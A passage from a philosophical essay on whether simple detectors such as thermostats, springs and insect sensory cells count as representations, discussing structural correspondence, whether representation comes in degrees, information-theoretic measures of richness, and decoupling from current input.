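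In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin proposes order in time as a richer relation that every detector must use. If a room goes from cold to warm to mild, the strip has to go through the matching shapes in the same order and at the same intervals, or the furnace will run at the wrong times. If an eagle appears, then a leopard, then a snake, the vervets should make the three calls in that order. Facchin argues that every detector must have this correspondence, because if the timing of its states were unrelated to the timing of events, being in a given state would not make any condition more likely, and the device would not be a detector.

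This correspondence is real, and a system that lost it would fail. But the calls can come in the wrong order only if some call is wrong when a monkey makes it. On a map, by contrast, every dot can stand for the right place and still be in the wrong position relative to the others. Since order in time gives a detector no separate way to be wrong, it is hard to see what that order adds to being right at each moment.

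### Using the states and using their relations

Artiga thinks the two sides probably mean different things by "using a structural correspondence", and gives two definitions. Both start with a set of vehicles and a relation V among them, which correspond structurally to a set of things and a relation H among those things. Under DEF1, there is a structural representation if the correspondence explains how the system uses the vehicles to do some task. Under DEF2, the correspondence must explain how the system uses both the vehicles and V. A traveller who knew only which dot on a map stood for which city would be using the map in the DEF1 sense, while one who also relied on the distances between the dots would be using it in the DEF2 sense.

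We can test whether a system uses V by distorting the match between V and H, which is how Gładziejewski and Miłkowski test a map. Artiga tries this in a thought experiment on a nocturnal cricket. Many bats find their prey by ultrasound, and the cricket's hearing organs respond to it. In the example, one cell is on when there is ultrasound and off when there isn't. The cell fires 50 times faster when on, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary noise. If V is "fires 50 times faster than" and H is "has 20,000 times the frequency of", there is a structural correspondence. The cell also satisfies DEF1, since it helps the cricket escape by being in the right state at the right time. If we then inject the cricket with a substance that makes the cell fire 100 times faster when on, without affecting when it is on, V no longer holds between the two states. But the cricket escapes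 from bats as often as before, so the cell fails DEF2.

This result depends on choosing the exact ratio as V. If V is instead "fires faster than", which is closer to the springs' "longer than", the injection doesn't change it. To disturb that relation, we would have to make the cell fire faster in silence than in ultrasound. The cricket would then flee in silence and ignore the bats, unless we also rewired the cells that respond to this one. So the cricket raises the same question as the scrambled thermostat, which is whether the tester may rewire the rest of the system. Artiga's treatment of a light-sensitive cell with many firing rates implies that the tester may. We can describe such a cell by listing each firing rate, the light level it goes with and the effect it has. As long as each entry stays correct, the relations among the rates could be anything.

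DEF2 can exclude even cells arranged like a map in the brain. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One hypothesis is that this layout saves energy by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If that is its only benefit, Artiga argues, we could move some of the cells without changing their connections or the parts of the visual field they respond to, and the animal would see as well as before. The spatial relations between the cells would then not contribute to vision.

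DEF2 still admits some very simple mechanisms. A bee learns to stick out its proboscis, a tongue-like organ, in response to a smell that regularly comes with sugar. Bees learn to connect sugar with colours and smells more easily than with other stimuli. Artiga takes this as a sign that associative learning tracks causes, though it may track only reliable correlations. When a bee learns to connect yellow with sugar, the vehicles are a state for *yellow* and a state for *sugar*, V is the strength of the connection between them, and H is the link in the world between yellow flowers and nectar.

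To apply the test, Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees nearby learn to connect pink with nectar, while bees beside a field of sunflowers learn to connect yellow with nectar. The garden bees' strong connection matches only a temporary link, so when the paint disappears they have no reliable way of finding food. The sunflower bees do better because their connection matches a lasting link. The match between V and H makes a difference, so associative learning satisfies DEF2. Yet the mechanism may consist of only two detectors and a connection, which is hardly the distinctive kind of representation structuralists were looking for. Artiga then considers stricter definitions, which add conditions on the structure's richness and its use without current input.

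### Raising detectors or lowering maps

If the springs have persuaded us that detectors and maps do not differ in kind, and we were already sure that maps represent, we should conclude that detectors do too. Nirshberg and Shapiro say that anyone who thinks structural representations meet Ramsey's job description challenge shouldn't be surprised if detectors also meet it, though they don't aim to defend detectors as such. On this view every spring in the series represents weight, and only the amount of detail varies.

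Someone who is already sure that detectors don't represent can draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise, as Facchin does. The firing pin of a gun moves when someone pulls the trigger, and gunsmiths include it for that reason, but a gun represents nothing. Facchin holds that detectors likewise only pass causes along, and that the same is true of inner maps. This conclusion covers only inner structures that are supposed to have original content, so it doesn't apply to a traveller's city map.

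Facchin starts from Gładziejewski's definition of a structural representation, which Facchin considers the most demanding. It requires an inner structure to correspond to its target. The system must use this correspondence to guide its actions, and must be able to use the structure when the target is out of reach and to detect the structure's errors. Facchin describes a robot whose detectors meet all four conditions as it searches a maze for a reward, and an imaginary smoke alarm that also meets them.

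The alarm hangs from the ceiling in a place where fires also give off a heavy, toxic smoke that stays near the floor after the flames are out. A capacitor in the circuit stores charge while the alarm detects a fire and releases it slowly afterwards, which keeps the bell ringing. A longer fire leaves more heavy smoke and more charge, so the charge corresponds to the amount of smoke, even though the heavy smoke never reaches the alarm. A timer and a heat-sensitive strip silence the bell if the room does not get hot, which allows the system to detect errors. The capacitor now satisfies the whole definition, but it works as a battery for the bell, and Facchin thinks a battery is plainly not a representation.

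One could reply that the capacitor has turned out to be a simple structural representation. Facchin answers that the timer and the strip change nothing about how the capacitor works or what it does for the alarm, so they can't have turned it into a representation. Ramsey's driftwood can become a map without changing physically, but only because it acquires a new use, whereas the capacitor's use stays the same. This answer won't persuade someone who thought the capacitor represented the smoke from the start. Maley reports that Facchin has since disavowed the paper's claims for conflating different types of structural representation.

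Both conclusions assume that a detector uses a structural correspondence as a map-reader does. To establish this, Facchin relies on order in time, and Nirshberg and Shapiro on something close to DEF1. A philosopher who insists on DEF2 can refuse to draw either conclusion about the cricket's cell, because the cell isn't a coarse map on that definition. But the bee's learned connection does satisfy DEF2, so that philosopher still has to decide whether two linked detectors represent as a map does, or whether using relations in this way is not enough to make a map a representation.

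## What it could mean to say that representation comes in degrees

"Representation comes in degrees" can mean at least five things, and they have different implications for the thermostat. The springs in Nirshberg and Shapiro's series differ only in how much detail they preserve, which might suggest that the finest spring represents weight to a high degree and the coarsest to a low one. The same reasoning would place the thermostat below the frog, and the frog below the person.

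| Claim | Everyday comparison | What follows for the thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Representing comes in amounts, and any amount is enough | A towel with a little water on it is wet | It represents, if it has any of whatever the amounts measure |
| Representing comes in amounts, and the comparison determines how much is enough | A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player | It may represent compared with a rock but not compared with a person |
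| Representing is all or nothing, with a blurred border | Someone halfway through a door has neither clearly left the room nor clearly stayed | It represents, or it doesn't, or it is a borderline case |
| Representing is all or nothing, and only features such as detail vary | A watch with a second hand is more precise, but no more a watch | Its lack of detail doesn't settle whether it represents |
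| "Representation" covers several concepts | One city can be bigger in area and another in population | It may represent in one sense and not in another |

Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others. For instance, the springs show that representations can be more or less detailed, but not that something can be a representation to a greater or lesser degree.

### Wet and tall

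Linguists call a word gradable if it can apply to things to a greater or lesser degree. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally 2005) treats a gradable adjective as a relation between a thing and a point on a scale. "Expensive", for example, relates a thing to its cost. To call something expensive without giving a figure is to say that its cost meets some standard, and adjectives differ in how they set the standard.

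"Wet", "bent" and "open" have a minimum standard. Let m(x) be the amount of wetness that x has, and let min(S) be the lowest point on the scale of wetness. Then x is wet if and only if

m(x) > min(S).

"Tall" and "expensive" have a relative standard, which depends on a comparison class C:

m(x) > norm(C).

Kennedy and McNally's example is the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was inexpensive for a space mission. In a conversation about things called "Pathfinder", which might include compasses and mountain bikes, it would count as expensive.

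We can tell the two kinds of adjective apart by what follows from them. "My hands are not wet, but there is some water on them" is a contradiction, whereas "Sam is not tall, but his height is normal for his age" is not. If the floor is wetter than the countertop, the floor is wet, but one rod can be longer than another without either being long.

Suppose someone ranks the thermostat above a rock because the thermostat uses a correspondence and the rock doesn't. If "represents" works like "wet", this ranking implies that the thermostat represents. If it works like "tall", the ranking doesn't imply this, since a child can be taller than a baby without being tall. Other adjectives, such as "full" and "dead", have a maximum standard, which means they strictly apply only at the top of the scale. "The thermostat partly represents the temperature" is therefore ambiguous. It implies that the thermostat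 represents the temperature if "represents" works like "wet", since a partially wet table is wet, but not if it works like "full", since a partially full glass is not full.

Under a relative standard, an engineer comparing household devices could truly say that the thermostat represents the temperature, and a psychologist comparing it with people could truly deny this, without the two disagreeing. A drawback is that we would then learn little from hearing that the thermostat represents the temperature if we already knew its position on the scale, just as we learn little from hearing that a man is tall if we already know that he is 190 centimetres tall.

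Kennedy and McNally also found that adjectives whose scales have no endpoints always take a relative standard, while those whose scales have an endpoint usually take it as their standard. A scale of representation seems to have a lower endpoint, because a thing can fail to use any correspondence at all. If "represents" follows the usual pattern, it is more like "wet" or "full" than like "tall". This is weak evidence, since the pattern has exceptions and philosophers can define a technical term as they like.

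### The bottom of the scale

Daniel Dennett's view of belief comes close to a minimum standard. He counts as a believer anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. This seems to make everything a believer, since we can predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, so the strategy doesn't help us predict anything more. He counts the thermostat as a believer, but as a degenerate case, because its links to the world are too limited to give its belief-like states much content.

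Dennett's degrees concern how specific a system's content is. A thermostat's mechanism could equally well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states about heat in particular. At most it "believes" that something is too F or too G. Suppose we give it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest supplier. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being reorganised, until its states can hardly be about anything but the heat in the room it regulates. According to *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post on this view, Dennett thinks there is no "magic moment" at which systems become complex enough to be real rational agents.

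Dennett holds that the success of the strategy is an objective matter, and he finds it intolerable that a device should be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. In a 2013 book, he often attaches the word "sorta" to intermediate cases. *Hold Your Definition*, a blog post on the book, describes "sorta" as an operator that allows approximate definitions. The word leaves open whether something that sorta represents is like the partially wet table or the partially full glass.

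The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed a continuum for representation itself in 1994. Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, believe this was the first such proposal. Clark and Toribio hoped to reconcile philosophers who explain thinking by inner representations with those who reject them, and described a "rich continuum of degrees and types of representationality". As Rutar and colleagues summarise it, the environment drives behaviour directly at one end, and behaviour depends entirely on inner states at the other. A process's position depends on how much computation it takes to turn sensory input into something the system can use. The thermostat would be very near the environment-driven end, because warmth bends the coil and the bend works the switch.

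It is less clear whether the low end of this continuum is a little representation or none. Facchin's *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* discusses the same 1994 paper, in which Clark and Toribio accepted that some simple robots, and devices like the governor that regulates an engine's speed, can work without representations because their surroundings supply a signal they can act on. They thought representations were hard to avoid only for "representation-hungry" problems, in which the target is absent or gives no simple signal. One of their examples is a macaque that sees another macaque grooming a high-ranking female and, long after the grooming has stopped, avoids fighting that macaque because the female might come to its aid. Facchin's example of a target without a simple signal is the pope's belongings, since a ring and a robe don't look alike.

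Facchin adds that Clark and Toribio borrowed a definition from the philosopher John Haugeland. Under this definition, a system that represents must use an inner stand-in to coordinate its behaviour with something "not reliably present". A thermostat responds only to the current temperature around it, so it does not meet the definition. If the definition marks the start of the continuum, the thermostat is at zero, and even a minimum standard would exclude it.

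### McCarthy and Searle on what thermostats believe

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribes beliefs to thermostats, partly to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy. He considers a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. On his account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and it need not understand the concept "too cold".

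McCarthy distinguished legitimate ascriptions of belief from useful ones. An ascription is legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but of little use, except that the case is simple enough to show what such an ascription involves. He did find some use for it at home when it was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither did, and the fault was a stuck valve.

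The philosopher John Searle thought this refuted the kind of theory McCarthy was defending. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that the study of the mind begins with certain facts, including that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that a piece of metal on the wall is not even a candidate for having them. In his view, a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, and it can't do so if thermostats have minds.

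McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him as ascribing beliefs to most of the machines in a room, including the telephone and the light switch. McCarthy had written of "most machines capable of problem solving performance", and had said that it was hard to ascribe beliefs even to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. By his criteria, the best ascription uses the fewest beliefs needed to account for a thing's behaviour, so a stone has none. He compared ascribing beliefs to thermostats with counting 0 and 1 as numbers. Nobody would need a number system if no set had more than one member, but a theory of numbers should include the simple cases.

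McCarthy is right that his view does not put beliefs everywhere, but this does not answer Searle's main objection, because the thermostat alone is enough to support it. It is also not obvious that the ascription is legitimate by McCarthy's own definition. If we learn that a woman believes the room is too cold, we expect her to put on a sweater, close a window or complain. If we learn it about a thermostat, we expect only that it will signal the furnace. McCarthy can reply that he meant to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without the others that usually come with them in people, but then it is doubtful that the ascription gives the same information about the thermostat as about the woman. Searle said openly that he was asserting his starting point without argument. That starting point is also about belief, so one can agree with him that thermostats believe nothing and still hold that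 the coil's bend represents the temperature.

Searle accepted that mental abilities come in degrees. He understood stories in English, understood them less well in French and still less well in German, and did not understand them at all in Chinese. But he insisted that a computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial understanding he had of German. So even if representation has a scale with a minimum standard, we need a separate argument to show that thermostats are above zero.

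### No sharp line, but still a difference

Representation might be all or nothing and still have borderline cases, as leaving a room does. Someone a mile from a room has left it no more than someone just outside the door, though someone in the doorway may be a borderline case. If representation works the same way, frogs and people both represent, neither more than the other, and thermostats might be borderline cases.

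This differs from the claim that any amount is enough, which leaves little room for borderline cases. Kennedy and McNally point out that a door that is not open is closed, whereas a door that is not large need not be small. They place things that are neither large nor small in a grey area between the two, and note that such borderline cases are a defining property of vague words.

The continuum fallacy is the mistake of inferring from the lack of a sharp line between two things that they don't really differ. Nobody can name the second at which day becomes night, but noon is still lighter than midnight. Applied to representation, the fallacy leads to contradictory conclusions. If we assume that no small change matters, we can start with people, simplify them little by little, and conclude that rocks represent, or start with rocks, add complexity little by little, and conclude that people don't.

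A gradual change in one property can also cause a sudden change in another. Nirshberg and Shapiro's springs become steadily coarser until, with loads of up to 15 grams, one of them never moves and is useless for weighing. The series has a sharp line even though the step size changes by the same rule throughout.

A difference in degree can matter even where there is no sharp line. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, with no single chemical explanation that covers just those behaviours. Explaining them by what the animal wants and thinks connects facts that physiology would treat separately. A thermostat's switching, by contrast, already has a single mechanical explanation, the bending of the coil. Animals could acquire additional ways of seeking food one at a time, so there may be no exact number at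 which talk of wanting becomes useful. But such talk is clearly more useful for an animal with fifty ways of finding food than for a device with one way of closing a switch.

Some of Searle's critics had pointed out that whether someone understands something can be a matter for decision. Searle agreed, but said his argument needed only clear cases on either side. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from vagueness alone, but it doesn't settle the case of the thermostat, because McCarthy was just as sure that the thermostat was on the other side. Vagueness usually makes people hesitate rather than disagree with confidence. People shown a man of middling height, for example, tend to be unsure whether he is tall. When informed people are confident in opposite directions about a device they understand completely, they may well be using the word in different senses.

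### Full representations with few features

Rutar and colleagues avoid much of this dispute by grading how much structure representations share with their targets and how far they depend on current input. They "do not argue that representationality itself is gradual", and they assume that there are genuine representations. Ordinary English gives this approach some support. People say that one map represents a city better than another, or in more detail, but they seldom say that it represents the city *more*. Kennedy and McNally use the same kind of oddity, as in "dinosaurs are more extinct than spotted owls", to identify adjectives that are not gradable.

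Saying that a system has the features of a representation to some degree doesn't tell us whether it is one. Rutar and colleagues describe a car alarm that makes a single sound whenever an obstacle is within a certain distance, and a better one whose pitch rises as the obstacle gets closer. They suggest that such a system could at some point become rich enough to be a genuine structural representation. Being a representation would then depend on a threshold of detail, and we would still have to explain why that much detail turns an alarm into a representation.

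Ruth Millikan remarks that detectors are representations "in the way zero is a number." The comparison suggests that detectors are fully representations, even though the remark sounds like a claim about low degree. Zero is as much a number as seven is, but it is a limiting case because it lacks some properties that other numbers have. For example, one cannot divide by it. On this reading, detectors likewise lack much of what makes other representations interesting. According to Artiga, philosophers who take this line still tend to see it as a drawback of their theories that they count detectors as representations.

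Artiga denies that it is a drawback, and argues that many detectors are full instances of representation because they play the explanatory role that representations should play. He accepts that they are unlike beliefs. Someone can come to believe that it rained yesterday by seeing puddles, hearing the rain or being told, and the belief may lead them to take an umbrella or stay at home. The cricket's bat-detecting cell has only one kind of trigger and one kind of effect. Artiga and Millikan agree that detectors represent, and largely agree about what they lack, but disagree about how much the missing features matter. Artiga in effect thinks that detectors lack only features that are typical of representations but not required, as penguins lack flight but are still fully birds.

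### Several concepts instead of one scale

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that any single concept of representation would satisfy everyone, including themselves. They think their three conceptions suit different research purposes. In the least demanding conception, representation is information, so even someone's heart rate represents their excitement.

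Representation as usable requires information that bears on the system's goals, a format that other processes could read, or both. A state can have one of these features without the other. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple linear readout could extract it. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable format, even though this information doesn't help the rat find food. The information would become useful if the rat needed a good place to climb out. Representation as used requires the state to have an actual causal effect on later processes, and eventually on behaviour or memory.

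Baker and colleagues say that the more restrictive of these concepts are not necessarily more correct, nor necessarily nested inside the others, so the concepts may not form a single scale. For example, a person's mental image of a unicorn may guide what they draw, so it can count as a representation in the sense that concerns use, but it is not clear what state of the world the image could carry information about.

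The thermostat also shows that the three concepts are not degrees. The coil's bend carries information about the temperature in a form that the switch can respond to, and the switch does respond to it. If we allow that a thermostat has a goal, it meets all three requirements. A pattern of brain activity that contained detailed, easily readable information about a face but had no effect on anything else in the brain would meet at most two. If the concepts were degrees, the thermostat would therefore represent to a higher degree than the brain activity.

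Pohl and colleagues (2026) instead divide representation into dimensions that neuroscientists can investigate separately. A neural response can be sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. By the same criteria, a thermostat's coil is sensitive to the room's temperature, invariant to light, and functional because it operates the switch. It is less specific to the room's temperature, because the anticipator also warms it, as would a candle held underneath.

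Several dimensions don't automatically combine into one degree of representation. Kennedy and McNally note that we can say a man is as wide as he is tall, because both are lengths, but not that he is as wide as he is punctual. If one system at least matches another on every dimension and exceeds it on some, we can rank it higher without deciding how much each dimension matters. A person's visual system plausibly outranks a thermostat in this way. But the thermostat ranks higher on use and the unused pattern of brain activity ranks higher on detail, so we have to decide how much each matters before we can rank one above the other overall.

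## Two scales: richness of the structure used and independence from current input

Most attempts to grade representations rely on two features. Richness is how much structure a system preserves and uses: how many states, relations and kinds of operation. Decoupling is the degree to which a state can vary and guide behaviour independently of current input. A street map rates high on both, since it preserves thousands of relations and a traveller can use it to plan a route from another continent. A thermostat's coil rates low on both, because the furnace responds to only two ranges of its bend, and the bend follows the temperature from moment to moment. A single scale isn't enough, because some systems are rich but tied to current input, and others are simple but can run for days without it.

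### More relations or finer states

Rutar and colleagues measure richness by how many relations among a vehicle's parts the system can exploit, and by how finely each part can vary, which they call "state space granularity". In their example, two maps of the same five cities differ only in granularity. Both maps put the cities in the same places and use a darker colour for a bigger city, but map x has two shades and map y has three. Both show that city D is bigger than city E, but only map y shows that D is smaller than A and B.

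Contour lines would enrich either map in the other way, by adding the relation "is higher than". But someone who can't read contour lines won't navigate any better with them, so Rutar and colleagues count only the relations that a user can exploit.

Finer states are not always better. The car alarm with a rising pitch helps a driver park because the driver can use more of the space. At high speed on a highway, the same gradations would be unnecessary or even confusing.

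A detailed representation may also be inaccurate. Someone who predicts that a friend will order green jasmine tea is wrong if the friend orders black tea with vanilla, whereas someone who predicts only "tea" is right. A finely graded spring that has sagged with age may give the wrong weight for every parcel, while a coarse switch is rarely wrong.

### Counting bits

Bits offer a simple measure of how finely a vehicle can vary. A vehicle with N distinguishable states can carry at most log₂ N bits. In Nirshberg and Shapiro's series of springs, the finest has about 100,000 distinguishable lengths between no load and 100 kilograms, so it can carry at most

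log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

The switch at the other end of the series can carry at most 1 bit. Both figures assume that every state is equally common. The switch carries only about 0.08 bits on average if one load in a hundred is heavy enough to trip it.

These figures measure capacity, and a system may use much less structure than its vehicle could carry. Suppose a warehouse fits the finest spring into a scale that does nothing but light a lamp when a crate weighs 50 kilograms or more. The spring still has 100,000 lengths, but the lamp's circuit sorts them into two groups.

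Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, also think that the absolute amount of information says little. They divide the mutual information between a feature s and a state r by the entropy H of one or the other:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is the share of the feature's variation that the state captures, and specificity is the share of the state's variation that the feature accounts for. In the warehouse, let s be the one fact that is needed, whether a crate weighs at least 50 kilograms, and suppose that all weights up to 100 kilograms are equally common. The lamp and the spring each carry the full 1 bit of information about s, so both have a sensitivity of 1. The lamp matches s more closely because its specificity is also 1, while the spring's is 1/16.6, or about 0.06, since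 most differences in the spring's length make no difference to s.

Counting bits would also rank parts of the brain in a strange order. Information about a source cannot increase as it passes along a causal chain (a theorem called the data processing inequality), so the early visual areas contain at least as much information about whether someone is looking at a face or a house as the later areas they feed. Pohl and colleagues point out that responses become more specific to such categories along the way, and more invariant to details such as the angle of view. The later areas are better at recognising objects partly because they have discarded information.

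Counting a system's states also doesn't show which relations the system uses. Artiga borrows an example from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, the numbers on players' shirts. People use these numbers only to tell players apart, or to tell that the player who scored is the one who committed a foul. Nobody learns anything by subtracting 7 from 10. A league with 100,000 players would need as many numbers as the finest spring has lengths, but people would still use only whether two numbers were the same or different. A shopkeeper with a good spring scale uses far more of the spring's structure when subtracting the weight of a jar, adding the weights of two parcels, or working out that one parcel is twice as heavy as the other.

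### Where extra information stops paying

If more information is not always better, there may be a right amount. The philosopher Martínez (2019) proposes in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots* that representations occur where adding a little more information stops improving accuracy much.

The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with messages too long to send in full. An encoder turns a message into a shorter signal, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the message from it. The rate is the number of bits available for the signal. The distortion is how much the reconstruction differs from the original, measured here by the share of binary digits that are wrong. For each level of distortion D, R(D) is the minimum rate that can achieve it.

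For the toss of a fair coin,

R(D) = 1 + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D),

where D is between 0 and ½. With no signal, the decoder has to guess and is wrong half the time. With 1 bit it is never wrong. To be wrong only a tenth of the time takes about 0.53 bits, the same figure as for the thermostat's unreliable contact. The curve between these points is smooth, so no rate stands out as a bargain. Martínez uses the coin as a model of a signal that tracks a single cue.

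He contrasts it with a world that contains two kinds of thing, such as two predators. Each kind has five properties. One is present half the time, at random, and each of the other four matches it 95 per cent of the time. A full description of the world at a given moment is a string of ten bits. With a signal of only 2 bits, the best strategy is to use one bit for each kind. The encoder sets the bit to 1 if most of that kind's properties are present, and the decoder then assumes that all five are.

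With no signal, half the digits come out wrong. One bit, used for one of the two kinds, reduces the errors to about 27 per cent, and a second reduces them to about 4 per cent. Eliminating the rest would take roughly another 2.3 bits. The curve therefore bends sharply at 2 bits, and Martínez calls this bend a sweet spot. He proposes that a signal is a representation if the system has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a coding strategy close to it. An encoder that relied on only one of the less reliable properties of each kind would also use 2 bits, but it would get nearly 7 per cent of the digits wrong and so miss the sweet spot.

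Richness therefore depends on whether a signal carries the right amount of information for the world and for the animal's needs. A 4.3-bit signal could copy this world perfectly, but on Martínez's proposal it would be no more of a representation than the 2-bit summary. An animal that sometimes wants a tree's fruit and sometimes its shelter has reason to care about many of the tree's properties. If it had only one fixed response, it would need to know about only one property, and the curve would be like the coin's again.

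The proposal works less well for quantities that do not come in clusters. If a scale's loads are spread evenly over its range, each additional bit halves the average error, so the curve has no sharp bend. Yet a scale or a fuel gauge seems at least as clear a case of representation as an alarm call. Martínez offers the proposal only for "a certain important family of cases", so these examples limit its scope but don't refute it.

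In a later paper, *The information-processing perspective on representation*, Martínez (2025) does not rely on the bend. The paper considers three quantities: the rate, the distortion, and the complexity of the encoder and decoder. A system is efficient if it could not reduce one of these without increasing another. Many combinations can be efficient in this sense, from rough signals that need few resources to exact ones that need many, and none is the best overall. Martínez adds that the standard of error has to come from something like natural selection, because any system would be efficient by some standard an observer could invent. Newman's argument about the cups made a similar point about relations.

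### Weighing a reading against an expectation

Philosophers have often treated decoupling as all or nothing. Rutar and colleagues point out that one thing can influence another to any degree, and compare this with a weighted average. Suppose a device estimates the temperature of a room by combining a sensor's reading with an expectation based on previous days:

estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × expectation,

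where w is between 0 and 1. If the reading is 26 degrees, the expectation is 20 and w is 0.25, then the estimate is

0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 20 = 21.5 degrees.

If the reading rose by one degree, the estimate would rise by only a quarter of a degree. We can therefore measure decoupling as 1 − w, which is 0.75 for this device. An ordinary thermostat uses no expected temperature, so its w is 1 and its decoupling is 0. The 21.5-degree estimate is still about the room the device is in, so a decoupled state need not be about something absent.

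The same estimate equals the expectation plus w times the difference between the reading and the expectation, or 20 + 0.25 × 6. Predictive processing, the theory of the brain that Rutar and colleagues work with, describes perception in this way. On this theory, the brain predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions, giving more weight to errors it takes to be more reliable. The weight can change with circumstances. In thick fog, for example, a driver does well to rely less on what they see and more on what they remember of the road.

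Rutar and colleagues cite evidence that parts of the brain differ in how independent their activity is from current input. They place the retina near the bottom of the scale, because light drives most of its activity. Even the retina predicts the signal at each point from the signals around it and subtracts the prediction, so that mostly unexpected differences go on to the brain. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, comes somewhere in the middle. In an experiment by Chong and colleagues, activity in this area contained information about how an object was rotating as it moved that was absent from the images people saw. The default mode network, a set of areas active when people daydream, remember the past or plan, is near the top.

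The weight may also change within one area. When researchers inactivated part of the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, cells in the primary visual cortex responded less to visual input, and when they excited it, the cells responded more. This fits the idea that the pulvinar helps to set w, but also a simpler mechanism that turns visual signals up and down without weighing them against any expectation. None of these experiments measured w itself, so the order from the retina to the default mode network is rough.

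Decoupling from current input is a property of particular states, not whole organs, so it also matters which activity in an area we consider. According to *Illuminating and Sniffing Out the Neuromodulatory Roles of Dopamine in the Retina*, the retina has its own daily clock, which can keep going without light cues or signals from the brain's main clock. This clock needs hardly any current input, whereas the retina's response to a flash depends almost entirely on it.

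### A stuck needle and a clock in the dark

Independence from current input counts in favour of a state only if the state keeps varying, continues to correspond roughly to its target, and affects what the system does. If representation simply increased with independence, the needle of a broken fuel gauge, stuck at half full with a w of exactly 0, would be an excellent representation. The needle might be said to represent something, since a driver who trusts it will be misled about the fuel, but a needle painted on the dial would be equally independent of the fuel and would represent nothing.

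Circadian clocks, the mechanisms behind the body's daily rhythms, meet all three conditions. *Circadian regulation of the PERIOD 2::LUCIFERASE bioluminescence rhythm in the mouse* describes mice that lived in constant darkness for three weeks. Researchers had destroyed the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the brain's main clock, in some mice and performed sham surgery on the others. Only the mice with an intact nucleus were still active at regular times. Circadian clocks also let animals prepare for regular events like daybreak, as *The Functional and Clinical Significance of the 24-Hour Rhythm of Circulating Glucocorticoids* points out.

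The mechanism doesn't need a brain. *Deregulation of the circadian clock constitutes a significant factor in tumorigenesis* states that the core of the clock exists in every cell with a nucleus and even in some bacteria. In mammals it is a feedback loop in which certain genes produce proteins that switch those genes off. *The role and implications of mammalian cellular circadian entrainment* reports that the rhythm continues in isolated slices of lung, liver and muscle.

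A clock of this kind can also be wrong. *The Novel Functions of M4 Muscarinic Receptors* gives the human clock's period as 24.2 to 25.1 hours, depending on conditions. A clock with a period of 24.5 hours loses half an hour a day, so after six days without light or other cues it is three hours late. Light normally resets the clock, so it depends on input in the long run but hardly at all from one hour to the next, and a single value of w can't capture both.

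Artiga describes the circadian clock as a detector of time that works offline, meaning that current input doesn't drive it. Calling it a detector is debatable, because during three weeks of darkness nothing outside the mouse triggers the clock each morning. Either way, the clock shows that a very simple mechanism can be highly decoupled from current input.

### Synchrony, snapshots and rehearsed routes

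Artiga's stricter definitions of structural representation add the features a detector seems to lack. They start from DEF2, which requires a system to use the relations among its vehicles as well as the vehicles themselves.

DEF3 also requires some component of the system to respond to those relations. The bee's learned connection between yellow and sugar probably fails this requirement. The strength of the connection affects what the bee does, but the bee need not have another component that responds to that strength.

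Neural synchrony is a better candidate. When someone looks at a yellow circle and a green square, different parts of the brain process colour and shape, yet the person doesn't see a green circle. On one hypothesis, the cells for *yellow* and *circle* fire in step to indicate that both features belong to the same object. Kreiter and Singer found that two cells in an awake macaque fired in step when a single bar crossed the parts of the visual field that both responded to, but not when two separate bars did. On this hypothesis, the relation "fires in step with" corresponds to "belongs to the same object as", and cells that respond only to simultaneous signals could detect the synchrony. The recordings support the correspondence but don't establish that the rest of the brain uses it, and Artiga acknowledges that the role of these rhythms is still speculative.

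DEF4 requires a system to use the structure richly, meaning that it performs different mathematical operations on its vehicles. Synchrony probably fails this requirement, because it always conveys the same thing, that two features go together. Artiga's example of a mechanism that meets it is template matching, which insects and other animals use to return to food. The animal stores a snapshot of the scene around the food, later compares it with what it sees, and moves to reduce the difference.

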